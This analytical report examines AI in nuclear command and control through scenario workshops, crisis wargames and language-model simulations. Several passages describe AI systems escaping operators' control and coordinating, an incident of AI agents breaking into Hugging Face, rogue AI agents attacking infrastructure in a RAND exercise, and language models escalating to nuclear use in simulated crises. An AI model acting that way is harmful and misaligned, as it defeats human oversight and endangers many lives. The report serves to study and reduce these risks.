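In the AI Stability Zone, states use AI in much of NC3 under agreed rules. After AI hallucinations led to near misses over Ukraine and Taiwan, frightened leaders responded with a declaration that every nuclear-armed state except North Korea and Israel has signed. AI helps to detect threats and refine options, but it may not change or recommend nuclear target lists. States demonstrate compliance partly through zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it.

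In the AI Arms Race scenario, states adopt AI quickly with no common controls or safety standards. Software updates nuclear target lists in real time, lawyers have found ways to approve the changes fast, and human oversight is mostly nominal. Governments deliberately keep their doctrine vague. The worst danger may be that "no one fully understands how war might begin".

In the Human-Controlled Stability world, states rely on old hardware and human procedures, and limit AI to logistics, maintenance and similar support. They do so partly because AI misread events in military exercises and nearly caused real clashes. But states disagree on what counts as a "critical function", some do secret research as a hedge, and AI may already be used in intelligence filtering and cyber defence.

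In the Asymmetric Instability scenario, the United States and China hold back, while Russia, Pakistan and North Korea use AI for early warning and even target selection, often with little human oversight. The United States and China then have to choose between staying vulnerable and doing the same.

The empty corner of the grid deserves more attention because it may be closer to the present than any of the four worlds. In it, nuclear forces would use little AI because their operators distrust it, regardless of what diplomats have agreed. Philip Reiner, who runs the Institute for Security and Technology, says in its *Bridging the Policy, Military, and Technology Fields* (2025) that NC3 operators are reluctant to build in powerful new tools because they lack trust and doubt the quality of the data. This restraint could disappear as soon as the tools improve, without any government deciding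 to abandon it.

The scenarios also treat near misses inconsistently. In both stable worlds, near misses push governments towards restraint, but in Asymmetric Instability they have no effect on the reckless states. IST does not explain the difference. The pessimistic version has more historical support, since the United States kept launch on warning after the false alarm of November 1979.

### A decision map for the AI Arms Race

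The Institute for Security and Technology asked participants to name the 8 to 10 main decisions or events that would have to occur before 2030 for each world to emerge. The map below shows such decisions and events for the AI Arms Race. It was created for this report and does not reflect what anyone said at the workshop.

| Step | Decision or event | Who could choose differently | Hard to reverse? | Signpost |
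|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ministries buy AI for conventional planning and targeting without securing separate access to the raw data | Purchasing officials | Not at first | Contract terms on data and interfaces |
| 2 | Nuclear powers promise human control of launch but agree nothing on warning or targeting | Heads of government | No, but limits get harder to check once systems are in use | Texts of new agreements |
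| 3 | One state connects its software to its nuclear warning centre | Defence minister, nuclear commanders | Not while the old procedure still has staff | Budget lines, testimony to legislators |
| 4 | That state closes the team that made the same assessments by hand | Defence ministry | **Yes:** a new team needs years of practice | Staffing plans |
| 5 | A rival fears falling behind and does the same | The rival's leaders | **Yes:** neither side wants to withdraw alone | Exercises, purchasing notices |
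| 6 | Planners on both sides use the minutes saved to prepare a faster launch | Heads of state | **Yes:** war plans and drills come to depend on speed | Changes in doctrine or alert drills |
| 7 | Commanders let software update nuclear target lists, with a quick human sign-off | Commanders, government lawyers | **Yes**, once lists change too fast for the old review | New legal guidance |
| 8 | A false alarm passes without harm, and the governments keep it secret | Political leaders | No, they can still disclose it | Leaks, unexplained alerts |

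Removing one step at a time shows which steps matter most. The same world still follows without step 8, because secrecy only makes correction less likely. Without step 5, the result is closer to Asymmetric Instability. If governments replaced the weak promise in step 2 with real limits on warning and targeting, and kept to them, the result would be closer to the AI Stability Zone.

The four steps that are hard to reverse come in a row, so it is easiest to act before step 4. This depends partly on how the map orders the steps. If planners prepared a faster launch before anyone closed the manual team, the opportunity would end earlier.

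Public evidence supports step 1, at least for the purchases, and step 2 is close to the actual position in late 2026. Public evidence does not establish steps 3 to 8. Outsiders can say that neither stable world has arrived, because both need agreed limits with ways to monitor them. But they can't tell whether the present resembles an arms race or the empty corner of the grid, because the difference depends on what happens inside warning centres they can't enter.

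A good signpost must be more likely in one world than in another. Rising budgets for military AI would fit both the Arms Race and the Stability Zone, so they do little to help planners tell which is coming. A refusal to discuss any inspection of warning software would be more informative. If planners start with even odds between those two worlds and see something four times as likely in the Arms Race as in the Stability Zone, they should raise the chance of the Arms Race to 80%. But the most informative signposts for nuclear systems, such as the staffing plan in step 4, are usually secret, so a government can watch for them more easily in its own ministry than in a rival's.

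### Scoring how one event affects another

A decision map shows the order of events but not how strongly each one affects the next. Cross-impact analysis, which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised in 1966, quantifies those effects. Analysts typically list 10 to 40 events and estimate the probability of each one by itself. They then ask experts how that probability would change if each of the other events happened. Finally, they check the answers for contradictions and run many simulated futures to see which outcomes are common.

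Take steps 5 and 6 of the map, with invented numbers. Experts put the chance that the rival copies the system (*A*) at 40%, and the chance that planners prepare a faster launch (*B*) at 30%. They add that if the rival does copy it, the chance of a faster launch is 60%. The rules of probability require that

P(*B*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*) + P(not *A*) × P(*B* given not *A*).

The chance of a faster launch without copying must therefore be 10%, because 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30. If the experts had said 80% instead of 60%, the futures with copying would contribute 32%, more than the 30% they gave for all futures together, so at least one of their answers would be wrong. People talking through a scenario can easily miss such a contradiction.

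Analysts can also use the numbers to test a remedy. If an agreement cut the chance of copying from 40% to 10%, the chance of a faster launch would fall from 30% to 15%. This holds only if copying causes the pressure for speed. If bad relations cause both, an agreement that doesn't improve relations would achieve less.

Cross-impact analysis takes a lot of expert time because experts must judge *n*(*n* − 1) effects for *n* events, which is 56 for the eight steps above and 1,560 for 40 events. The method also handles lasting conditions such as rivalry badly, because it was designed for events. Intelligence analysts therefore often replace the probabilities with pluses and minuses, which are quicker to assign but don't reveal contradictions of the kind described above. IST asked its participants about feedback loops but did not ask them for scores.

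Experts in a workshop can suggest events that a lone analyst would miss, and analysts can then use cross-impact analysis to check whether the experts' beliefs about those events are compatible.

### What the IST workshop found

IST wrote the scenario texts for the participants and warns that they "should not be viewed as fact". The published findings are much shorter. Soon after the workshop, Reiner said that military purchasing could not keep up with innovation. He expected AI to "seep into" warning, the merging of intelligence and the drafting of options, despite the operators' distrust. He also said that governments lacked ways to signal credibly how they use AI.

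The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* (December 2025) listed three takeaways. The first is that strategic stability depends on human control, transparency and shared definitions. The second is that the policy, military and technical communities urgently need war games designed for AI in NC3, to test decision-support tools under pressure. The third is that no existing framework credibly covers certifying and verifying AI in military systems, let alone in NC3.

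Two of these takeaways should carry less weight because participants had already read in the description of Human-Controlled Stability that states define critical functions differently and that verification is an "ongoing challenge". They may well have agreed for good reasons, but it is impossible to know whether they would have raised these problems without the prompt. The call for war games is better evidence of what the discussion added, because nothing in the scenario texts suggests it.

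Neither account gives the lists of 8 to 10 decisions, which would be the most useful product for anyone trying to prevent the AI Arms Race. Nor does either report how many participants supported each takeaway or which world participants thought most likely. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) has since set up four working groups. Its *Meet the Executive Committee Members, Working Group Co-Chairs, and Working Group Experts* (2026) reports that 83 people met in May 2026 and says final recommendations will follow by late 2026.

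### Canadian and British alternatives

Two other governments have helped produce scenarios with more than two uncertainties. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, describe a workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025, which the Centre for International Governance Innovation and Canada's Privy Council Office held for about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives. They combined five paths for AI capabilities, two levels of human control over AI, and three patterns of competition (many leading developers, two, or one), which gave 30 combinations. They chose five of these as scenarios, deliberately favouring extreme and neglected ones.

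The discussion produced a route to nuclear war that IST's grid would not include. In one scenario, the United States alone controls a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. Several participants called nuclear confrontation "the first and main risk" there, because a rival might strike before the power gap grew too wide. Some added that the rival would only need to believe that the other side was close to superintelligence. War could then begin without any AI in NC3, so even perfect rules for warning software would not prevent it.

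Cass-Beggs and da Mota sort policies into "no regrets" actions, which are useful in most scenarios, and "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one. The first group includes limits on AI in key military decisions. The term "no regrets" is used loosely, since a useful action may still not be the best one. Cass-Beggs and da Mota conclude that governments should start on both groups at once, because waiting to see which scenario arrives might take too long.

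The British scenarios come from a more elaborate process. For its first set, developed in 2023, the Government Office for Science consulted more than 70 experts and identified five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Analysts compared the outcomes in pairs and removed combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent. Ruling out a single pair, such as weak AI with almost total automation, removes eight combinations. Thirteen remained, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative.

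The 2026 edition uses six uncertainties: capability, access to models, security, adoption, job losses and global cooperation. Its five scenarios range from Slow Burn, in which progress slows and security measures contain most harms, to Take-Off, in which misaligned AI controls critical systems and automated decisions could escalate a conflict. The scenarios leave out any action by the British government so that departments can test their own policies against them, and no probabilities are attached to them. The guidance tells departments to ask what signposts they would have to measure to know which future was approaching.

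In the Open Frontier scenario, published on 15 June 2026, operators occasionally lose control of AI systems, which then coordinate in vast numbers. Events matched part of this scenario less than a month later, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The danger was evidently real, but a broad set of scenarios will nearly always contain something that later happens. It would be more impressive if a department had changed a plan because of the scenario before July, but no such case is publicly known.

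The Canadian scenarios were less helpful on this point. To limit the number of scenarios, Cass-Beggs and da Mota assumed that AI below human level would be mostly controllable. Participants still raised the danger of "autonomous agent collusion", which is a good reason to let people add to a scenario as well as analyse it.

RAND Europe's work mainly ranks issues. In *Strategic competition in the age of AI*, Black, Eken and colleagues (2024) call deep uncertainty about AI's effects one of their most important findings. They set initial priorities and say these should change as evidence improves. According to Biometric Update's *RAND warns of hostile use of AI deepfakes, risks to privacy, democracy*, the British defence and foreign ministries commissioned the work, which rates the possible impact of AI-enabled information manipulation as high. A ranked list can include dangers that don't fit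 a grid, but it is less useful for finding decision points because it doesn't show how one danger leads to another.

### Whether the method improves decisions

These exercises add little to the mostly anecdotal evidence that scenario planning improves decisions. The Government Office for Science says that departments have used its earlier scenarios widely and regularly ask for them, but this shows demand rather than better policy. IST and the Canadian organisers did not compare their participants with similar people who did not take part.

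A fair test would randomly assign officials to a scenario workshop or to an ordinary briefing of the same length. Both groups would then plan for a new case, and assessors would judge the plans without knowing who wrote them. Even this test would measure the quality of the plans rather than their results, because nuclear crises are too rare to show which plans work.

There is better evidence that scenarios can distort judgement. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that both this and a Soviet invasion of Poland would happen. The second group's estimates were about three times as high, even though relations could also break down without an invasion. The political psychologist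 Philip Tetlock later found that experts who worked through many possible futures for a country could give them probabilities that added up to well over 100%.

IST's exercise is open to this effect because it told participants not to "fight the scenario". The rule is sensible, since a group that keeps arguing about whether a world is likely will never reach the decisions that lead to it. Using several contrasting stories also gives less support to any one of them. But the effect can outlast the workshop if officials remember the most dramatic world when they set budgets. Organisers could reduce it by asking participants before and after the exercise how likely each world is, and being suspicious of any large rise that nobody can explain with new evidence.

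Using only two uncertainties can hide other causes. IST's grid has no axis for political tension, which mattered in the false alarms of 1983 and 1995, although its texts mention the wider political climate. The argument for using only two is that adding more could produce dozens of worlds, too many to discuss in a day, and that participants can raise missing causes themselves.

Adding more uncertainties helps only up to a point, because someone still has to decide which combinations to drop. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that its scenarios generally assume that better AI will lead to wider use, and that very capable AI could still be little used. Nuclear command is one of the more likely places for this to happen if operators remain as distrustful as Reiner described. An easier safeguard is to give each finished decision map to a fresh group and ask them to find a path to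 nuclear use that includes none of its steps.

Invited experts may also share assumptions. IST's workshop included a former head of US Strategic Command, serving Pentagon officials and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Palantir. They know things outsiders cannot, but some work for companies that sell AI to the armed forces. IST's account names no official from any other nuclear-armed state, although all four worlds depend on what other governments do.

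The field is also small, so when its workshops agree, some of the agreement may come from people who have read and advised one another. Saltini, who co-wrote the proposal for a ceiling on launch risk, advised IST on its workshop. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025) describes another day-long workshop on the same subject, held six weeks before IST's. For a later event, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) gave participants a paper by Austin Long, who now sits on IST's executive committee.

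A large group therefore gives less reassurance than its size suggests. Suppose that *n* experts each estimate a probability, and that the correlation between any two experts' errors is *r*. Their average is then about as reliable as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent experts. For 60 experts and a correlation of 0.3, that is only about three. Inviting another 60 from the same circle would hardly change the result, whereas even a few people who make different mistakes could improve it.

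IST has created a working group on global perspectives, which may help. It would also help if participants wrote their lists of decisions before hearing anyone else's. The most informative test would be to give the same four worlds to separate groups in cities such as Beijing, Islamabad and Washington. Decisions that appeared on all three lists would deserve priority, and any that appeared on only one would show planners what the other two groups had missed or taken for granted.

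## Crisis games and experiments with human players

In a wargame, people have to make choices while an opponent is also choosing, whereas separate groups in three capitals would still only be describing what their governments might do. Jacquelyn Schneider directs the wargaming programme at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. In an interview with the institution, she defines a wargame as having human players, rules, consequences and an immersive scenario. Armed forces have used the word more loosely, for anything from a board game to a political discussion around a table.

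In a workshop, an officer can say that his country would raise its alert level to show resolve, and the discussion moves on. In a game, another team may see the alert, mistake it for preparation to attack, and move its own missiles. The officer then has to respond to a crisis that he helped to create. The game's rules determine how much each side can see and what its weapons achieve.

### One game or many

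Armed forces usually play a game once, or once a year. A single game can show that a course of events is possible, given those players and rules, but not what caused the outcome, because nobody knows what the same people would have done without an AI tool, for example.

In an experimental game, researchers keep the rules simple, run the game many times with different players, and change one factor. They might give half the teams a warning from AI software and the other half the same warning from human analysts. If they assign teams at random and those warned by the software raise their alert level more often, the software is the likely reason. In *Play to prevent*, a commentary for the European Leadership Network, Rautenbach (2025) urges governments to fund such games on AI decision support in nuclear command. It describes the method but reports no results.

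The sample size in such an experiment is the number of teams, since players on the same team influence one another. Suppose that 10% of teams would use a nuclear weapon without the AI tool and 20% would with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 200 teams in each group, or 2,000 people in total if each team has five. Hardly anyone can recruit that many officers, so experimenters are better off studying more common choices that come earlier in a crisis, such as whether a team raises its alert level or hands a task to software.

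Even a striking result is imprecise when it comes from few games. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *nuclear war games* (2024), a blog post, describes a game about a war between the United States and China. The game's designers ran it 15 times, and three runs ended in general nuclear war. If the runs were independent, the true rate for that game could plausibly be from 4% to 48%. The game also assumed the war, so the result doesn't measure how likely such a war is.

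### Proud Prophet

The best-known game of the older type is Proud Prophet, which the Pentagon held in the summer of 1983. *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, an article in the US Army War College's War Room, reconstructs the game. The economist Thomas Schelling proposed it and led the umpires. Several hundred people played around the clock for 12 days, spread over seven weeks. The American side followed existing NATO doctrine and a realistic version of the nuclear war plan. Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary of Defense, and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, secretly made the final American decisions through stand-ins.

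The game opened with a Soviet biological attack on Bonn, the West German capital, and NATO needed four days to work out who was responsible. Soviet and allied forces then invaded and used chemical weapons against air bases. When they began to break through, Weinberger ordered the use of a limited number of low-yield nuclear artillery shells. The Soviet team responded with similar weapons. Both sides moved on to larger weapons and then to strategic strikes on military targets, which also hit cities. They used a hotline to explain what they were doing, but neither believed the other. Weinberger finally ordered an all-out attack, and the game ended with half a billion dead.

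Rautenbach writes that Proud Prophet helped shift American policy away from the idea that nuclear escalation could be controlled. The public evidence is thin because censors removed the findings from the declassified report, so the claim rests largely on the accounts of two participants. Paul Bracken recorded the game, and Phillip Karber helped create it and stood in for Weinberger. According to Bracken, Weinberger and Vessey threw out several strategic concepts afterwards, including launch on warning and the early use of nuclear weapons.

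The part about launch on warning is wrong as a statement about policy. The option stayed in the American war plan, and three decades later Obama was still asking planners to rely on it less. Weinberger himself may well have lost faith in it. Proud Prophet probably changed the beliefs of a few very senior people, but nobody has shown publicly that it changed American plans.

Even an accurate game with senior players may not change policy. In 1964 the Pentagon ran two games on Vietnam, Sigma I and Sigma II, whose players included the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, and the Air Force chief of staff, Curtis LeMay. Each side answered the other with slightly stronger attacks, and the games suggested that American intervention would be long, expensive and unpopular at home. Schneider says the players ignored the results and later recommended the policies that had failed in the games.

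Proud Prophet is also weaker evidence about Soviet behaviour than people tend to assume, because the Soviet players were Americans, mostly Pentagon staff and intelligence analysts, using Soviet war plans as American experts understood them. American planners had expected the Soviet Union to accept a ceasefire after a limited nuclear strike, but in the game it retaliated massively. War Room takes this as a sign that the players on the American side misunderstood Soviet doctrine. The game usefully showed that two groups of Americans disagreed about the Soviet Union, but it could not show which group was right.

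### The Hoover games

Schneider's games are closer to experiments. Her International Crisis Wargame series ran for three years with 580 players in about 115 teams. The Hoover Institution designed it to study how cyber operations affect nuclear stability and keeps the materials in a public archive so others can repeat the game.

The series concerned weaknesses in nuclear command, control and communications that a hacker could exploit. Schneider reports that the danger came from misplaced confidence, and that cyber operations did not create the uncertainty and fear that might push a government to launch early. AI software that gives leaders a clear picture of a crisis could also create misplaced confidence, even if nobody has hacked it. A second series, with more than 200 players over two years, tested how the structure of early-warning networks affects stability, but Schneider was still writing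 up the results at the time of the interview.

Schneider's third series of games puts AI into a crisis between the United States and China. Players get a new AI-enabled weapon system and choose how to use it. Then something goes wrong with it, and they decide whether to keep using it. About 300 people had played when Schneider described the preliminary findings. They generally did not trust the AI. They wanted help from machines but kept some human oversight, even where this made their forces less effective. Language models that played the same game also mostly chose to keep some human control.

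This result seems encouraging, and it is compatible with the experiments on automation bias, because people can choose to keep control and still use it badly. To test whether oversight works, researchers would have to run a game in which players get some wrong recommendations and have little time, then count how many of the wrong ones they catch.

### Threats backed by an automatic launch

Perimeter's designers wanted to guarantee retaliation, but a leader might also automate a launch to win a confrontation. A threat to start a nuclear war over a limited aim is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite retaliation. A computer would carry out the threat despite that risk unless somebody programmed it to take the risk into account, so giving it the decision could make the threat more believable. Strategists compare this to a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel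 out of the window.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested this idea on British voters and Members of Parliament in *Out of the Loop Again*, later published in peer-reviewed form as *Delegating Destruction* (2026). The study is a survey experiment, not a wargame, because participants read a story and answer questions without facing an opponent. In the story, Russia invades Estonia in 2030, and Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain or elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version Putin keeps the decision to launch, and in the other an AI system launches automatically when Russian sensors detect a NATO attack.

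| Sample | Design | Belief that Russia would launch | Opposition to defying the threat | Fear of an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Each read one version | 12 points higher with automation | Higher | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Each read one version, with milder wording | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
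| 117 MPs, October 2024 | Each read both versions | No difference (about 39% for both) | 9 points higher | No significant difference |

The MPs' answers only partly fit the theory that automation makes people back down by making a launch more believable. The MPs became more willing to back down but did not think a launch was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less certain of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer. MPs may also have thought that an automatic system would give them a better excuse to offer voters. But the nine-point change is a net shift of only about ten MPs, and they may have guessed what the researchers were looking for because they read both versions.

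The story also skipped the hardest part of making such a threat, which is making it credible. Everyone was told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order and, in the automated version, that the system was switched on. In a real crisis, Russia would have to convince NATO of this without revealing the program's code, and it would have a reason to bluff. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz accept that leaders may find it hard to make such claims credible, and call the effects meaningful but modest. They still think a reasonable suspicion that the system exists could be enough to make an opponent hesitate.

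If Schwartz and Horowitz are right, the important decision comes before any crisis, when a leader chooses whether to build such a system and announce it. They propose a binding agreement among nuclear powers not to automate launches, written into each country's own law, though they concede that verifying it might be impossible. They also want NATO to play wargames on automated threats. These would fill a gap left by their survey, which ends when the respondent answers. It can't show what Russia would do if NATO defied the threat, or whether a NATO country would respond by automating its own weapons.

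### Attacks that nobody can trace

By October 2025, RAND had held 52 sessions of an exercise series on AI crises, using nine different scenarios, according to Girven, who works on the series. The sessions use a format called "Day After", in which participants spend two hours playing senior officials who have to advise their head of government. They work through two turns of a scenario written in advance and face no opposing team, so the exercises fall somewhere between a workshop and a wargame.

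*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports on a series of four game sessions that began in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack hits vehicles, drones, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are still spreading. OpenAI also took about a week to trace the real break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

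The players' preferred response depended almost entirely on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to mobilise forces to deter further moves, for example around Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. Preparing to fight China would have made it hard for the United States to ask for that help.

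The exercise therefore exposed a decision point before attribution, when players had to choose whether to act on a best guess or wait for better evidence. Waiting gives a real attacker more time, while mobilising too soon could start a war over an accident. The players looked for "no-regret" options, meaning steps that would help no matter who was responsible. These included strengthening cyber defences for military command systems and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. They also wanted a channel for discussing rogue AI with China, set up before any crisis. The channel that the two governments announced in September 2026 is meant to serve roughly this purpose.

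The players' suggestions for fighting the AI agents ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over an area. Some of these weapons are conventional, but the best-known way to produce a very large pulse is to explode a nuclear weapon high above the Earth. Smith and colleagues do not specify which kind the players had in mind. If a government considered the nuclear kind, a rogue AI could lead to nuclear use without any false warning of a missile attack, and other countries would have to decide within minutes what the launch meant.

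Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. In one session, 9 of the 12 players were junior analysts. The players' concern about attribution is more credible because it came up in all four sessions, although a scenario that hides the attacker is bound to make players wonder who it is. The finding that the responses were incompatible is more informative, because it came from the players rather than from the scenario.

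RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila used the same format in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session in each country, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer has the government's financial backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable model that anyone can download and run, with few safeguards, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer no longer solves the problem.

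The officials got stuck on earlier decisions than the Americans did. They had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to one. They then had to decide whether to act against a company their own government had promoted, while relying on that company's account of how dangerous its model was, which is a new form of supplier dependence. The officials suggested using public funding and purchasing contracts to get better information from developers, which would have to happen before a crisis gave the developer something to hide. They also debated whether to share intelligence about the attacks only with close allies or more widely, possibly even with adversaries.

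None of these sessions tested nuclear use. RAND's American players might have started a confrontation over Taiwan, but the exercise did not play it out, and the European scenario concerned crime. Both exercises help show what a government would want to know in the first days of an AI crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), in the same series, covers AI and biological risks and proposes capabilities that include better disease surveillance and early warning.

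### An AI opponent in the Arctic

AI caused the crisis in the RAND exercises, but in a game at George Mason University in November 2025, ChatGPT played Russia against 15 defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries (Wolfe, 2026, *Playing the Adversary*). In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform with a naval escort near Svalbard, inside Norway's exclusive economic zone. The NATO players had 30 minutes each turn to agree on a response by majority, and NATO took no joint action if they didn't reach one.

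The designers told ChatGPT how much weight to give different Russian institutions. They also gave it a penalty for escalation, based on the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. ChatGPT kept up the pressure without starting open conflict. It invented a legal justification for the Russian presence. When Norway later tried to board the platform, it sent armed coast guard ships, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic oil and released staged video of the boarding. These moves split the attachés between those who wanted to keep pressing and those who feared losing the public argument.

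ChatGPT, playing Russia, never made a nuclear threat. Four specialists on Russia who reviewed the game thought the model's behaviour was too calm and logical, lacking the sudden risk-taking and displays of force that they associate with Putin. Wolfe attributes this partly to the escalation penalty and partly to its training, but separating the two would take more games with the penalty removed, and some with human experts playing Russia for comparison. ChatGPT also made factual mistakes, such as offering Poland better terms for Russian liquefied gas, which Poland does not buy.

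Officers who train only against such cautious systems may be unprepared for an opponent that does not weigh every risk. American planners made a similar mistake before Proud Prophet, when they assumed that the Soviet Union would respond to a limited strike as they would.

### How much the players can tell us

Hardly any of the players in these games would make the real decision. Schneider finds that expertise matters much more in technical and tactical games than in games of grand strategy, where undergraduates often play like senior officials. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a review of 162 paired experiments in which elites generally responded to a change in the scenario the same way the public did. They also cite studies showing that the two groups differ a good deal in how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Games are therefore better for estimating how much an AI tool changes people's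 choices than for estimating how often leaders would launch.

Nationality may matter more than rank. Schneider says American players nearly always start by gathering intelligence and playing for time, while some foreign groups are more aggressive. In one of her games, South American officers were more likely than NATO players to attack an opponent's nuclear forces early. She thinks this may be because NATO officers have been discussing nuclear stability for fifty years. Most of the players in the games described here were American or European, so their results are a poor guide to a crisis between, say, India and Pakistan.

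Players in a crisis game do not expect to die, and it is hard to say which way this biases the results. They may take risks they would never take in a real crisis, or hold back because their colleagues are watching. Random assignment does not solve this problem. If real fear makes people rely more on a machine's advice, researchers who run a calm game will underestimate automation bias, however carefully they design it.

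Designers also influence the outcome through the rules. In the Sigma games, the umpires decided how well bombing worked. If they had been more optimistic, the same moves would have made escalation in Vietnam look sensible. In RAND's sessions, players discussed courses of action that the designers had prepared and presented as the work of fictional staff. Publishing the rules and raw data lets others check how much the outcome depends on these choices, but governments rarely allow this for their games. Schneider says that modern reports are usually summaries written for the sponsor and tend to omit embarrassing remarks.

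Rautenbach argues that people behave more realistically in games than in surveys, because they are immersed in a contest and their choices have consequences. That is plausible, but there has been no real AI-assisted nuclear crisis to compare the games with. A better argument for games is that players run into problems nobody listed in advance, whereas a survey can only measure reactions to options its author has already thought of. Schneider's players were overconfident when one might have expected them to be afraid. The attachés quarrelled over a legal claim that had no basis in law. RAND's players found that the response to one attacker would ruin the response to another.

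Researchers can then use a survey to measure what they observed in a game. They could give several hundred officials the first turn of Robot Insurgency and ask whether they would mobilise against China or ask for its help. Some would read that intelligence agencies were 50% sure China was responsible, and others that the agencies were 70% or 90% sure. The answers would show how much certainty officials want before they act, and whether they want less when the estimate comes from an AI system.

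## Crisis simulations played by language models

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can play every role in a crisis game. A research group can run hundreds of games between models in a few hours, then change one sentence of the scenario and run them all again, whereas an experiment with 2,000 human players would take years to arrange. The results might be evidence about nuclear crises or only about the models, and some may just reflect the rules of the game.

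### The studies of 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put off-the-shelf models in charge of invented nations. The models chose from a fixed list of actions that ranged from messages and trade agreements to cyberattacks and a nuclear strike. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), every model escalated early on by a statistically significant amount. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, but most models had rare cases of violent or nuclear escalation. A Stanford HAI policy brief on the 2024 study cites an earlier finding, from 2021, that wargames with heavy computer automation were more likely to lead to nuclear use.

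*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with national security experts, which Rivera's study had not done. Both groups were given the same crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. The models were more aggressive than the experts, and their choices changed with the details of the scenario. Schneider, who runs the Hoover games, co-wrote both papers.

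Developers have since replaced the models in these studies, so the results say little about the systems that armed forces might buy now.

### Payne's tournament

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a longer game in which a player's reputation could matter. Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play it. Each model played each rival six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

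Two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, face each other. Alpha has 1,944 warheads and 16 army divisions, and Beta has 347 warheads and 140 divisions. On each turn, a model assesses the situation in writing, forecasts the opponent's next move and then makes its own. Each move includes a public signal of intent and an action, which need not match the signal. Both sides move at the same time.

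The actions come from an escalation ladder, a list of what a state can do in a conflict, ranked by severity. Payne cut Kahn's 44 steps to 30 and gave each a value, but showed the models only the descriptions, not the values.

| Part of the ladder | Options | Values | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concessions | 8 | −95 to −5 | Complete surrender; a symbolic gesture of restraint |
| Status quo | 1 | 0 | All forces return to their positions before the crisis |
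| Conventional pressure | 11 | 3 to 100 | Protests, sanctions, all-out conventional war |
| Nuclear threshold | 5 | 125 to 450 | Announcing that nuclear weapons are "under consideration"; one tactical strike |
| Nuclear campaign | 4 | 575 to 950 | Striking a base in the enemy's homeland; threatening its cities |
| Strategic nuclear war | 1 | 1000 | Attacking the capital and population centres |

The scoring matters as much as the escalation ladder. After each turn, territory shifts towards the side that acted more forcefully, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side that gets 5 points ahead wins. The game can also end by surrender, by both sides launching everything at once, or at the turn limit, but not by agreement. Threats against cities have their full effect on territory only after one side has used a tactical nuclear weapon. Payne included this rule so that threats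 would need proof of resolve, but it also gives each side more to gain from a tactical strike.

### How often the models used or threatened nuclear weapons

The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level.

| Model | Nuclear signalling (125+) | "Tactical use" (450+) | Strategic threat (850+) | Strategic nuclear war (1000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
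| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached 450 or above in 95% of the games (20 of 21), and 850 or above in 76%. Headlines gave 95% as the rate of nuclear use, but that is probably too high, because the levels above 450 include the threats at 850 and 950. A side that only threatened cities therefore seems to count as having used nuclear weapons. Payne mentions three cases in which strategic threats came before any nuclear use. If those were three separate games in which neither side used a nuclear weapon later, the rate of nuclear use would be 17 of 21, or 81%.

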